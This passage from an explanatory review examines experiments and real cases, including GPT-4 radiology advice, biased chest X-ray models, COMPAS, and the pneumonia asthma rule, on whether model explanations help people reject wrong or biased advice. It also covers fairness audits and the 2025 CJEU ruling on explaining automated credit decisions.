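But the groups received different advice as well as different explanations. GPT-4 solved one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. If radiologists would otherwise have missed that case and 90% of them followed the correct advice, this alone would raise their accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues therefore ran a regression that controlled for whether the advice was right, and step-by-step reasoning still did best. They also compared the groups on only the cases where all three forms of advice were right or all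 three were wrong. On those cases, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were right 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for those with a diagnosis only and 95.8% for those with the ranked list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This check leaves out many of the cases where advice could have mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. The last column of the table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw just a diagnosis. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making correct advice more convincing. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation was wrong, 94% of radiologists followed the step-by-step version and 81% followed the version with little or no reasoning.

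### When the model is better than the people it advises

Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. The apartment model was also more accurate on ordinary apartments than the people who used it. The two dermatology models scored 81% and 86.5% on their own test sets, above the averages of the doctors they advised.

In this situation, people can improve just by agreeing with the model more often, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. That may have happened in the 2025 dermatology study. In the 753 cases used to compare eye movements, dermatologists disagreed with the model 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them, so agreement rose by about 1.9 percentage points. The model was right 86.5% of the time. If the dermatologists had chosen the extra agreements at random, their accuracy would have risen by about 1.4 points,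 half the gain the study found.

A hospital or bank that keeps a person involved to catch the model's mistakes needs that person to reject wrong advice. Higher average accuracy in diagnosis helps patients whatever the reason for it, but it doesn't show that people are rejecting wrong advice. Experimenters can check this by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice, as Spitzer and colleagues did.

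### What separates the gains from the null results

The type of explanation might matter. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that saliency maps and other feature attributions mostly improve doctors' opinions of a system, while similar past cases or familiar medical concepts help their decisions more. One of the studies they review found that accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when 16 readers saw similar cases. But the evidence is thin. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, neither examples nor feature attributions improved appropriate reliance. The 2024 dermatology system's explanations also had little effect on accuracy, even though they used terms its users knew.

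In several settings, people seem to do worse when they get too much information. In the first two apartment experiments, people who could see all eight weights were worse than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions and estimating ordinary prices. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. The dermatology system that showed one explanation did better than the one that showed them all, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

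Thinking about the case before accepting the advice also seems to help. In the apartment experiment, seeing the weights no longer harmed participants' decisions when they made their own estimates first. Raees and Papangelis likewise list "cognitive forcing" (designs that push people to engage with a decision) among the methods that improved reliance. Such designs can work without explaining the model.

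### Making advice cheaper to check

According to the most promising account of when explanations help, they can reduce over-reliance by making advice easier to check. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking against how much a correct answer matters to them. People are less likely to accept advice blindly when they write an important email to their boss than when they judge the mood of a tweet.

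Suppose a loan officer needs 20 minutes to check a recommendation, and that this time costs £10. One recommendation in five is wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and each error the officer finds saves £80. The expected benefit of a check is

0.2 × 0.5 × £80 = £8

The officer is better off accepting the advice unchecked. If an explanation points to the evidence and cuts the check to 10 minutes, the cost of checking falls to £5 and checking becomes worthwhile. An explanation that takes time to read and doesn't shorten the check gives the officer no reason to start checking. If an error costs £500 instead of £80, the officer should check with or without an explanation, and the explanation would only save time.

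This could explain why experiments disagree, since explanations differ in how much work they save. A saliency map shows a surgeon where to look, but the surgeon still has to decide what the region means. A marked sign of melanoma is easier to verify, because a dermatologist can check the spot for the black dots. But even marking these signs did not reliably improve diagnoses, so the account is still more a promising hypothesis than an established rule. In the eye-tracking results, when dermatologists agreed with the model, their eyes paused on an average of 14.2 points without explanations and 16.7 with them. This doesn't settle the question, because the extra pauses add up to less than a second and could reflect either more checking or more reading.

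On this account, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. GPT-4's written reasoning may not match how it reached a diagnosis, but if the reasoning mentions a finding on the scan, a radiologist can check whether the finding is there. A better diagnosis would then show that the explanation supplied useful evidence about the patient, but it wouldn't necessarily show that anyone understood the model.

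Loans are harder to check than scans, because nobody can look at an application and see whether the borrower will repay. Knowing that the applicant's district contributed −0.28 to the score doesn't make repayment any easier to judge, but it shows the officer which entry to verify first. Comparing the recorded address with a utility bill takes a minute or two.

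## Experiments with people: do explanations help them notice a biased model?

These experiments test whether people notice when an explanation shows that a model made a decision for a bad reason. Researchers build a model they know is biased and vary what participants see of it. They then record whether participants call the model unfair, how much they trust it, and whether they copy its bias in their own decisions.

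### Saliency maps of the wrong part of the X-ray

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause.

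The clinicians diagnosed two patients without a model's advice and were right 73.0% of the time. They then diagnosed six patients with advice, which came from an ordinary model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

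| Source of the advice | Advice only | Advice with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the maps improved accuracy by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This could be due to chance, though the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. But even a 7.2-point improvement would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased advice. Clinicians who ignored that advice would have stayed at about 73% accuracy. The maps improved accuracy about as much with the ordinary model, by 1.5 points, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians tell good advice from bad.

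The map for the age-based model highlighted features such as bone density, which is often low in people over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Pneumonia affects the lungs, so a model that focuses on bones is probably responding to something else. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had expected the clinicians to notice this and disregard the model's advice.

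However, a clinician who sees highlighted bones has to think of age, without any prompt on the screen, to realize that the model is using it. A clinician could still have rejected the advice because the model was ignoring the lungs, but that requires knowing that models can be systematically wrong. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know this, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, so many of them may have seen an odd map without taking it as a warning. A map of the bones also doesn't make it easier to check whether the patient has pneumonia.

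Jabbour and colleagues suggest that training or written explanations might work better. They also note that they used an online survey, and that other clinicians might understand such maps better than those who treat patients on the wards. Still, the result raises doubts about the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

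### Accurate details that distract from a simple rule

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used a model whose bias people can recognise without medical knowledge. The model predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which they need to practise law. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass.

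On data from about 20,000 real candidates, this model is right 93.7% of the time. A rule that passed everyone would be right 94.8% of the time, because most candidates pass. The two rules differ only for Black men, whom the model predicts will fail. Since that prediction lowers accuracy, most of the Black men in the data must have passed.

In the experiment, 83 online participants looked at eight candidates and predicted whether each would pass. Correll and colleagues divided them at random into groups that saw different amounts of information:

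- The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model.
- The second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- The third group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of the three most similar candidates.

All the information was correct, but some of it was misleading. The researchers showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which made it harder to see that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

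People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups combined. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the first group. The first group rated the model's fairness across races 3.9 out of 7 on average, while the other two groups each rated it 4.8. The groups did not differ clearly in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics.

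In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group worked out the rule. The groups were small, so the exact differences are uncertain, but agreement, trust and satisfaction with the explanations were highest in the group that saw the most detail.

This is evidence against a certain kind of dashboard, not against interpretability, because none of the added details described how the model reached its predictions. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out measures of each input's importance, which would have revealed the model's dependence on race and gender. The whole model can be described in one sentence, and most people who read that description would probably object to the model. But real explanation tools commonly include accuracy figures and similar past cases,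 so a developer could produce the same effect without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Understanding a biased model lowers trust in it

By contrast, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found in surveys of 818 people, most of them not experts, that those who understood a biased model better tended to trust it less.

The study's model recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw explanations from one of five tools, one of which, SHAP, offered two kinds of chart. They looked at seven decisions, one of which compared a man and a woman who were identical in every other input, although the model approved only one of them.

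After each decision, participants answered questions about what the model had done, whether it was biased and how much they trusted it. These are the average total scores:

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, stacked bars | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5, a table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
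| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Ceteris-paribus profiles are curves that show how the output would change if only one input changed. Readers have to work out from the curves how much each input mattered, while the first four displays show it directly.

Across participants, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues then estimated how much of this ran through perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives

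0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

so an extra point of comprehension went with about 0.63 fewer points of trust by this route. Among people who perceived the same amount of bias, comprehension had no detectable link with trust. This suggests that understanding the model lowered trust because it exposed the bias.

These correlations alone can't show what caused what, because people who are suspicious of loan models might read the charts more carefully. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three more comparisons, each changing one thing. The effects below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

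| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a busier display in place of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first comparison supports the causal reading most directly. The model and the curves stayed the same, but adding the values made people understand more, see more bias and trust the model less. However, the group without the values came from the earlier surveys, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

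Compared with the simpler display, the busier one added curves that appeared when people moved the mouse over an input. People's comprehension barely changed, but they saw the same biased model as less biased and more trustworthy. This fits the bar exam experiment, although the extra curves might also have raised trust by making the tool look thorough.

The most encouraging result came from replacing the biased model with a fairer one. Kaufman and colleagues trained the fairer model to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates, which lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 79.0%. With a display designed to be easy to understand, people trusted the fairer model more than the biased one, so their trust responded to a real difference between the models.

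People's judgements of bias were far from perfect, though. Some considered the fairer model discriminatory just because its inputs included sex and age. Participants' own interests also seem to have affected their trust, which was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected the model to give them a loan, or expected a refusal and agreed with it. This difference was much larger than any display produced, but people who already trusted the model may have been more willing to agree with it.

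### People can notice a bias and still follow it

Kaufman and colleagues' participants rated a model but did not decide on any loans. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) also measured decisions. In this study, 350 online participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. They saw the predictions of a model that favoured men. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay.

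For some participants, the model used the applicant's gender directly, and for others it used the applicant's college. College was a proxy for gender because some of the colleges were women's colleges. The explanations were bar charts of each input's contribution to the prediction, much like the attributions for the loan score.

Participants judged ten applicants before anyone mentioned fairness. They judged ten more after the researchers told them how differently the model treated men and women. Some of those who saw colleges also learned which ones had mostly female students. The table summarises the statistically clear effects. Decisions count as more equal when participants approved women and men at more similar rates.

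| Change | Model uses gender | Model uses college |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | More people noticed the bias; decisions became less equal | No change in noticing; decisions became less equal |
| Disclosing the bias, and the link with college where relevant, without explanations | No change in either | More people noticed the bias; no change in decisions |
| The same disclosure, with explanations | No change in either | More people noticed the bias; decisions became more equal |

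The explanations therefore helped participants notice the bias when they listed gender by name, but not when the applicant's college acted as a proxy for it. In both cases, the explanations led participants to approve fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions. One participant who had seen a women's college count against an applicant wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Without explanations, people relied on their own impressions of the colleges.

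A loan officer could make the same mistake with the loan score. The officer might read a large negative attribution to district as a sign that district 1 is a bad area, and the attribution wouldn't show that district is a proxy for ethnicity.

The explanations also made participants more accurate. However, the researchers had created the bias by assigning gender so that women in the data repaid less often, which meant that anyone who copied the model's bias tended to be more accurate. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have made the explanations look successful.

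Disclosing the bias helped most when participants had explanations and the model used applicants' colleges. These participants knew that some colleges were proxies for gender, and the chart showed them how much the college had counted against each applicant. Yet their decisions were not clearly more equal than those of people given neither explanations nor a disclosure. The disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm the explanations caused. Participants always received it after reviewing the first ten applicants, so practice may account for some of the change.

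### Telling people about the bias

If people struggle to infer a model's bias, an institution could state it next to every recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested such a display in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. It shows the size and direction of a model's ethnic bias and how much each input contributes to it.

In the experiment, 48 people without legal training granted or denied parole in invented cases based on American criminal records. Each person made some decisions alone, some with a model's advice, and some with advice and the bias display. The researchers simulated the advice and the displays. The advice was right exactly half the time for every group, and a random-number generator supplied the bias figures. The advice was therefore equally fair throughout, but nobody could use the display to correct a real bias.

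For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured how much accuracy differed between Black and White candidates and between men and women, regardless of which group's accuracy was higher.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap in accuracy by ethnicity | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
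| Gap in accuracy by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Agreement with the advice | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The gaps were much smaller with the bias display than when people decided alone, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the display made decisions fairer. It is unclear from the paper how much the display added to plain advice. They write in the abstract that it improved fairness "marginally" over unexplained advice, but in the conclusion they call the difference significant. For each fairness measure, they report one test across all three conditions and no separate test comparing the two kinds of advice. They did compare the two on a measure of accuracy, and found that a larger share of people's parole denials were correct with the display (62.8%) than with plain advice (53.5%).

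A more serious problem is that people made four times as many decisions with the display as they did alone, and the gap measure shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even for someone with no bias. In eight decisions, a person judges four Black and four White candidates, so a single lucky guess in one group changes the gap by 25 points. Because the measure ignores the direction of the gap, averaging over participants does not cancel out these chance differences.

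If someone is right 60% of the time regardless of ethnicity, and each decision is independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps shrink in much the same way and are never larger than these. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions. But this calculation reproduces most of the reported improvement, so the study provides little evidence that the display made anyone fairer.

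The other results do not depend on this measure. People agreed with the advice about as often with the display as without it, so there was no clear fall in automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically. Daish and colleagues tested this only across all the displays together. A more direct test would compare displays that stated a high bias with those that stated a low one, since people who used the information should agree less when the stated bias was high. The display also made the system significantly harder to use. Participants correctly identified the size of the bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so they often misread even a direct statement of it.

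A plain written warning is easier to read. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice except on one type of sample, which it always got wrong. "Bias" here means this consistent error, not unfairness to a group of people.

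In an experiment with 198 people, half read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. While the AI was advising them, the warned group misclassified about 17% of the critical samples, compared with about 30% for the other group. After the researchers switched the AI off, the error rates were still about 14% and 28%, so people had learned the AI's mistake and kept making it.

In another experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. This group made fewer errors on the critical samples than students who received no information, and did no worse on the samples where the AI was right. The warning therefore seems to have reduced reliance on the AI mainly when it was wrong.

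In a third experiment, people who had been warned still made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked without it. The task was much easier to check than a loan application, since anyone could look at the sample and compare the colours.

### Why detecting bias and raising trust can conflict

The bar exam and loan experiments seem to give opposite results on whether more information raises or lowers trust in a biased model. Much of the difference is explained by what the displays showed. Most of Kaufman and colleagues' displays listed sex as an input and stated its effect on the decision. Correll and colleagues' dashboard listed race and gender among many other facts about the candidate and didn't indicate that only those two mattered. The saliency maps and the charts with college names fall in between, because they contained evidence of the bias that readers had to interpret.

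The instructions probably mattered too. Kaufman and colleagues asked after every decision whether the model included discriminating factors, which prompted people to look for bias. But the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and Goyal and colleagues' participants judged their first ten applicants without any mention of fairness. In laboratory tests with planted signals, explanations also worked better for users who already suspected a problem. Medical expertise did not make up for the lack of a prompt in the X-ray experiment, perhaps because clinicians can know what pneumonia looks like without knowing how a model can go wrong.

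Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works, because an explanation that exposes a biased model should lower trust in it. A lender who chose among Kaufman and colleagues' six displays by trust would pick the ceteris-paribus profiles. But people who saw those profiles perceived the least bias, even though the model approved men about 17 times as often as women. A vendor that wants customers to feel confident has a reason to choose them too.

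A better test is to show people the same display with a biased model and a fair one, and see whether their trust differs. It did with Kaufman and colleagues' clearest display. Even when trust differs, a bank would still need to check its loan officers' decisions. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw gender in the explanations rated the model as less fair but still approved fewer women.

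## Systems in use: how biases came to light, and what required explanations deliver

Cases from medicine, the courts and lending show how people discovered flaws in real models, and whether the institutions responsible then acted on them.

### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protection

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Another method produced human-readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what followed.

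The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have withheld the treatment that kept their risk low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The project therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could change the weight for asthma by hand.

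Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same kind of data, with records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They fitted an additive model that also included ten interactions between pairs of inputs. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The additive model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The neural network of the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these data, so the readable model came close to matching it.

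The new model again rated asthma as protective. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that this, too, is because such patients may get treatment earlier. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, explains that the rule-based system had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers had therefore known about the asthma pattern since the 1990s but not the others, which the neural network had probably learned too.

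This example is the best argument for reading a model. Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the asthma problem, because hospitals had treated those patients the same way and the low predicted risk would have proved correct. Someone had to see the rule and know that asthma is dangerous. Whether the pattern is a flaw also depends on how people use the model, which the formula alone doesn't show. In a 2022 talk, Caruana said the unrepaired model was good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under normal care, but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

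The repair also takes judgement. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it treats asthma as harmless, while redrawing it requires an estimate of how much asthma raises the risk. The data can't supply that estimate because they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment. If a developer removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, related inputs such as wheezing might pick up part of the pattern.

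### Chest X-ray models that recognised the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease almost perfectly from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out how they worked. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease.

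The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same collections, but about 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other hospitals. This drop showed that something was wrong but didn't reveal the cause. Saliency maps then highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. When DeGrave and colleagues altered features like these, the predictions changed.

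The outside test revealed the failure, the maps suggested a cause, and the edited images confirmed it. DeGrave and colleagues add that an outside test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. For instance, if hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that recognises the patient's position will do well at all of them.

The conditions favoured saliency maps, because the researchers already suspected a shortcut and the letters were plainly visible, as the hospital tags were in Adebayo and colleagues' laboratory tests. The models the researchers examined were reconstructions of published research, so the case provides little evidence about whether a hospital that had bought such a model would have looked for the problem.

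### A health score that predicted costs instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial score, which did not use race, by comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large hospital.

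Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically enrolled patients in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias arose because the developers used future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an outcome audit that checked only those predictions would have passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with a different outcome, the patients' health.

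Reading the formula would probably not have helped much, since every weight could be sensible for predicting costs. The important fact, that the model predicted costs, was in its description, which anyone could understand without knowing how the model worked. But that fact would only have raised a suspicion. The researchers needed health records to show that the choice to predict costs harmed Black patients, and by how much.

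The developer then confirmed the result on data from about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as costs. This reduced the excess chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute over a decision-support model also began with an outcome audit. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Rudin's group trained its short rule list on data from the same county. The company behind COMPAS replied with its own figures, which supported its claim that a high score meant much the same for Black and white defendants.

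| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated lower risk, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows and the company on the third. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the rows are connected. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, v the share of its higher-risk defendants who are rearrested, and m the share of its rearrested defendants whom the score missed. The share of harmless defendants whom the score rates as higher risk is then

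p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The figures in the table give about 44% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants, which matches the first row apart from rounding. If v were 61% and m were 38% in both groups, the formula would still give 41% for Black defendants and 25% for White defendants, because their arrest rates differ. When they do, no score can equalise all three measures unless it makes no mistakes. People must decide which kind of equality matters most, and whether arrests are a fair measure of crime when the police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely.

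Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, replied that secrecy was the more fundamental problem. ProPublica had also used a statistical model to argue that race affected the scores even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues objected that this model got the influence of age wrong. They found little evidence that COMPAS depended on race in any other way, but couldn't be certain without the formula and most of the inputs. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, and no outsider could tell whether clerical errors were responsible.

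Their point about mistakes is convincing, because a defendant can't challenge a wrong entry without knowing what went into the score. But publishing the formula might not have ended the argument over fairness, since the figures in the table would be the same whether it was secret or public. Rudin's short rule list uses age and prior offences, so it too can produce unequal errors if the groups differ in either.

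The institutions changed little. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard an appeal from Eric Loomis, who argued that a secret score had made his sentencing unfair. The court let judges keep considering COMPAS scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it required a written warning about the tool's limits. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, such warnings helped only partly.

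### Student loans, welfare and credit since 2025

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. According to the attorney general, the company's model used the average default rate of each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and the company had not tested the model for this. It had also given some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. Goyal and colleagues had used colleges as a proxy in their experiment two years earlier. Anyone with a list of Earnest's inputs could have suspected that the college default rate was a proxy, but measuring the harm required data on who was refused.

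A readable model can also be biased even after its developers have tried hard to prevent it. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a June 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation, describes a model that the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. It was an additive model of the type Caruana and colleagues used, with 15 inputs, and the developers left out nationality and gender. The city's own audit still found that it wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others.

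The developers largely removed the gap by giving some training records more weight. But when the city tried the model on new applications, it showed a different bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Being able to read the model had not prevented either bias. The model was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

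*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) allows a more direct comparison between a readable model and a black box. Alcarva trained several models on 20,000 real loan applications to an online lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The inputs included no sensitive traits. Alcarva compared the models' decisions for a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and social position, with those for other applicants.

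The main measure was the disparate-impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. If a lender approves 80% of one group and 60% of another, the ratio is 0.75. Under the usual American rule of thumb, described in lecture slides by Digital AI Finance, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of disparate impact.

| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
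| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, the readable model's ratio of 0.67 would mean approving 40% of the disadvantaged group, and the neural network's ratio would mean approving about 35%. The readable model was fairer by this measure, but its ratio was still well below 0.80. The invented loan score has the same problem because district is a proxy for ethnicity. If income and years employed follow a bell curve, the score approves about 35% of group B and 47% of group A, a ratio of 0.73.

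A low ratio does not prove that a model treats anyone unfairly. In a discussion paper, ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, distinguishes disparity, bias and discrimination, and notes that deciding whether a disparity is discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. Alcarva also compared approval rates among applicants who repay, and found that the logistic model's rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group. Higher default rates in that group can't fully excuse the gap, since all the applicants compared repay. But the COMPAS arithmetic shows that such gaps can appear even when a score means the same thing for both groups.

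The last row of the table complicates the case for readable models as a remedy for bias. Adversarial debiasing trains a model to predict repayment while making it hard for a second model to guess the applicant's group from the predictions. The resulting model was more accurate than the plain logistic regression and came much closer to equal approval rates. Another method, giving some training records more weight, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Neither method requires anyone to understand the model, but the lender must know which group its past applicants belonged to. The evidence comes from a single lender, and Amsterdam's experience suggests that a bank should check whether the improvement holds for new applications.

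### The biases that nobody found

Outcome audits exposed most of these flaws, but this doesn't show that audits are the best way to find bias. A case becomes known only if someone finds the bias and makes it public, and the chance of that depends on who had access to what.

Suppose 100 models in use are biased. In 60 of them, the bias produces a gap in outcomes between groups, and in the other 40 only someone who reads the formula could discover it. Outsiders can compare outcomes for 30% of the models but can read the formulas of only 5%. Even if both methods always work, outsiders will find 18 biases by comparing outcomes and 2 by reading formulas. In the public record, outcome audits would look nine times as productive as reading formulas, although the biases they can detect are only one and a half times as common.

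Another reason the record may understate the value of reading a model is that a bank that corrects a bad weight in its own model before release has little reason to tell anyone. The pneumonia case became public because researchers wrote about it, and they had a stake in its lesson because they were developing readable models.

Failed explanations are just as hard to find. If an auditor looks at a SHAP chart, sees nothing suspicious and approves a biased model, the failure goes unrecorded unless someone later discovers the bias another way. We therefore can't use case evidence to estimate how often any method misses a bias. Laboratory tests with planted biases can measure this, but only for the biases researchers think to plant. The chest-pain pattern went unnoticed for about two decades in data that specialists had examined for exactly this kind of problem.

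### What European law gives a refused applicant

A legal duty to explain decisions could bring more biases to light, because refused applicants have a reason to look for them. In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, so the refusal was hard to understand.

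The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in February 2025. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment, sets out what a company owes the person under the General Data Protection Regulation:

- It must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result.
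- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.
- If the company believes that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The second point describes a counterfactual explanation, and a lender could satisfy it by telling the loan applicant that 0.28 more income would have been enough. That alone probably wouldn't satisfy the first point, because it leaves out the address. Under the ruling, using a readable model isn't enough either, since a bank that sent the applicant the loan score's formula would still have to explain it.

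The fourth point prevents companies from simply invoking secrecy. A bank that fears people will game its model can argue for secrecy, but someone else decides.

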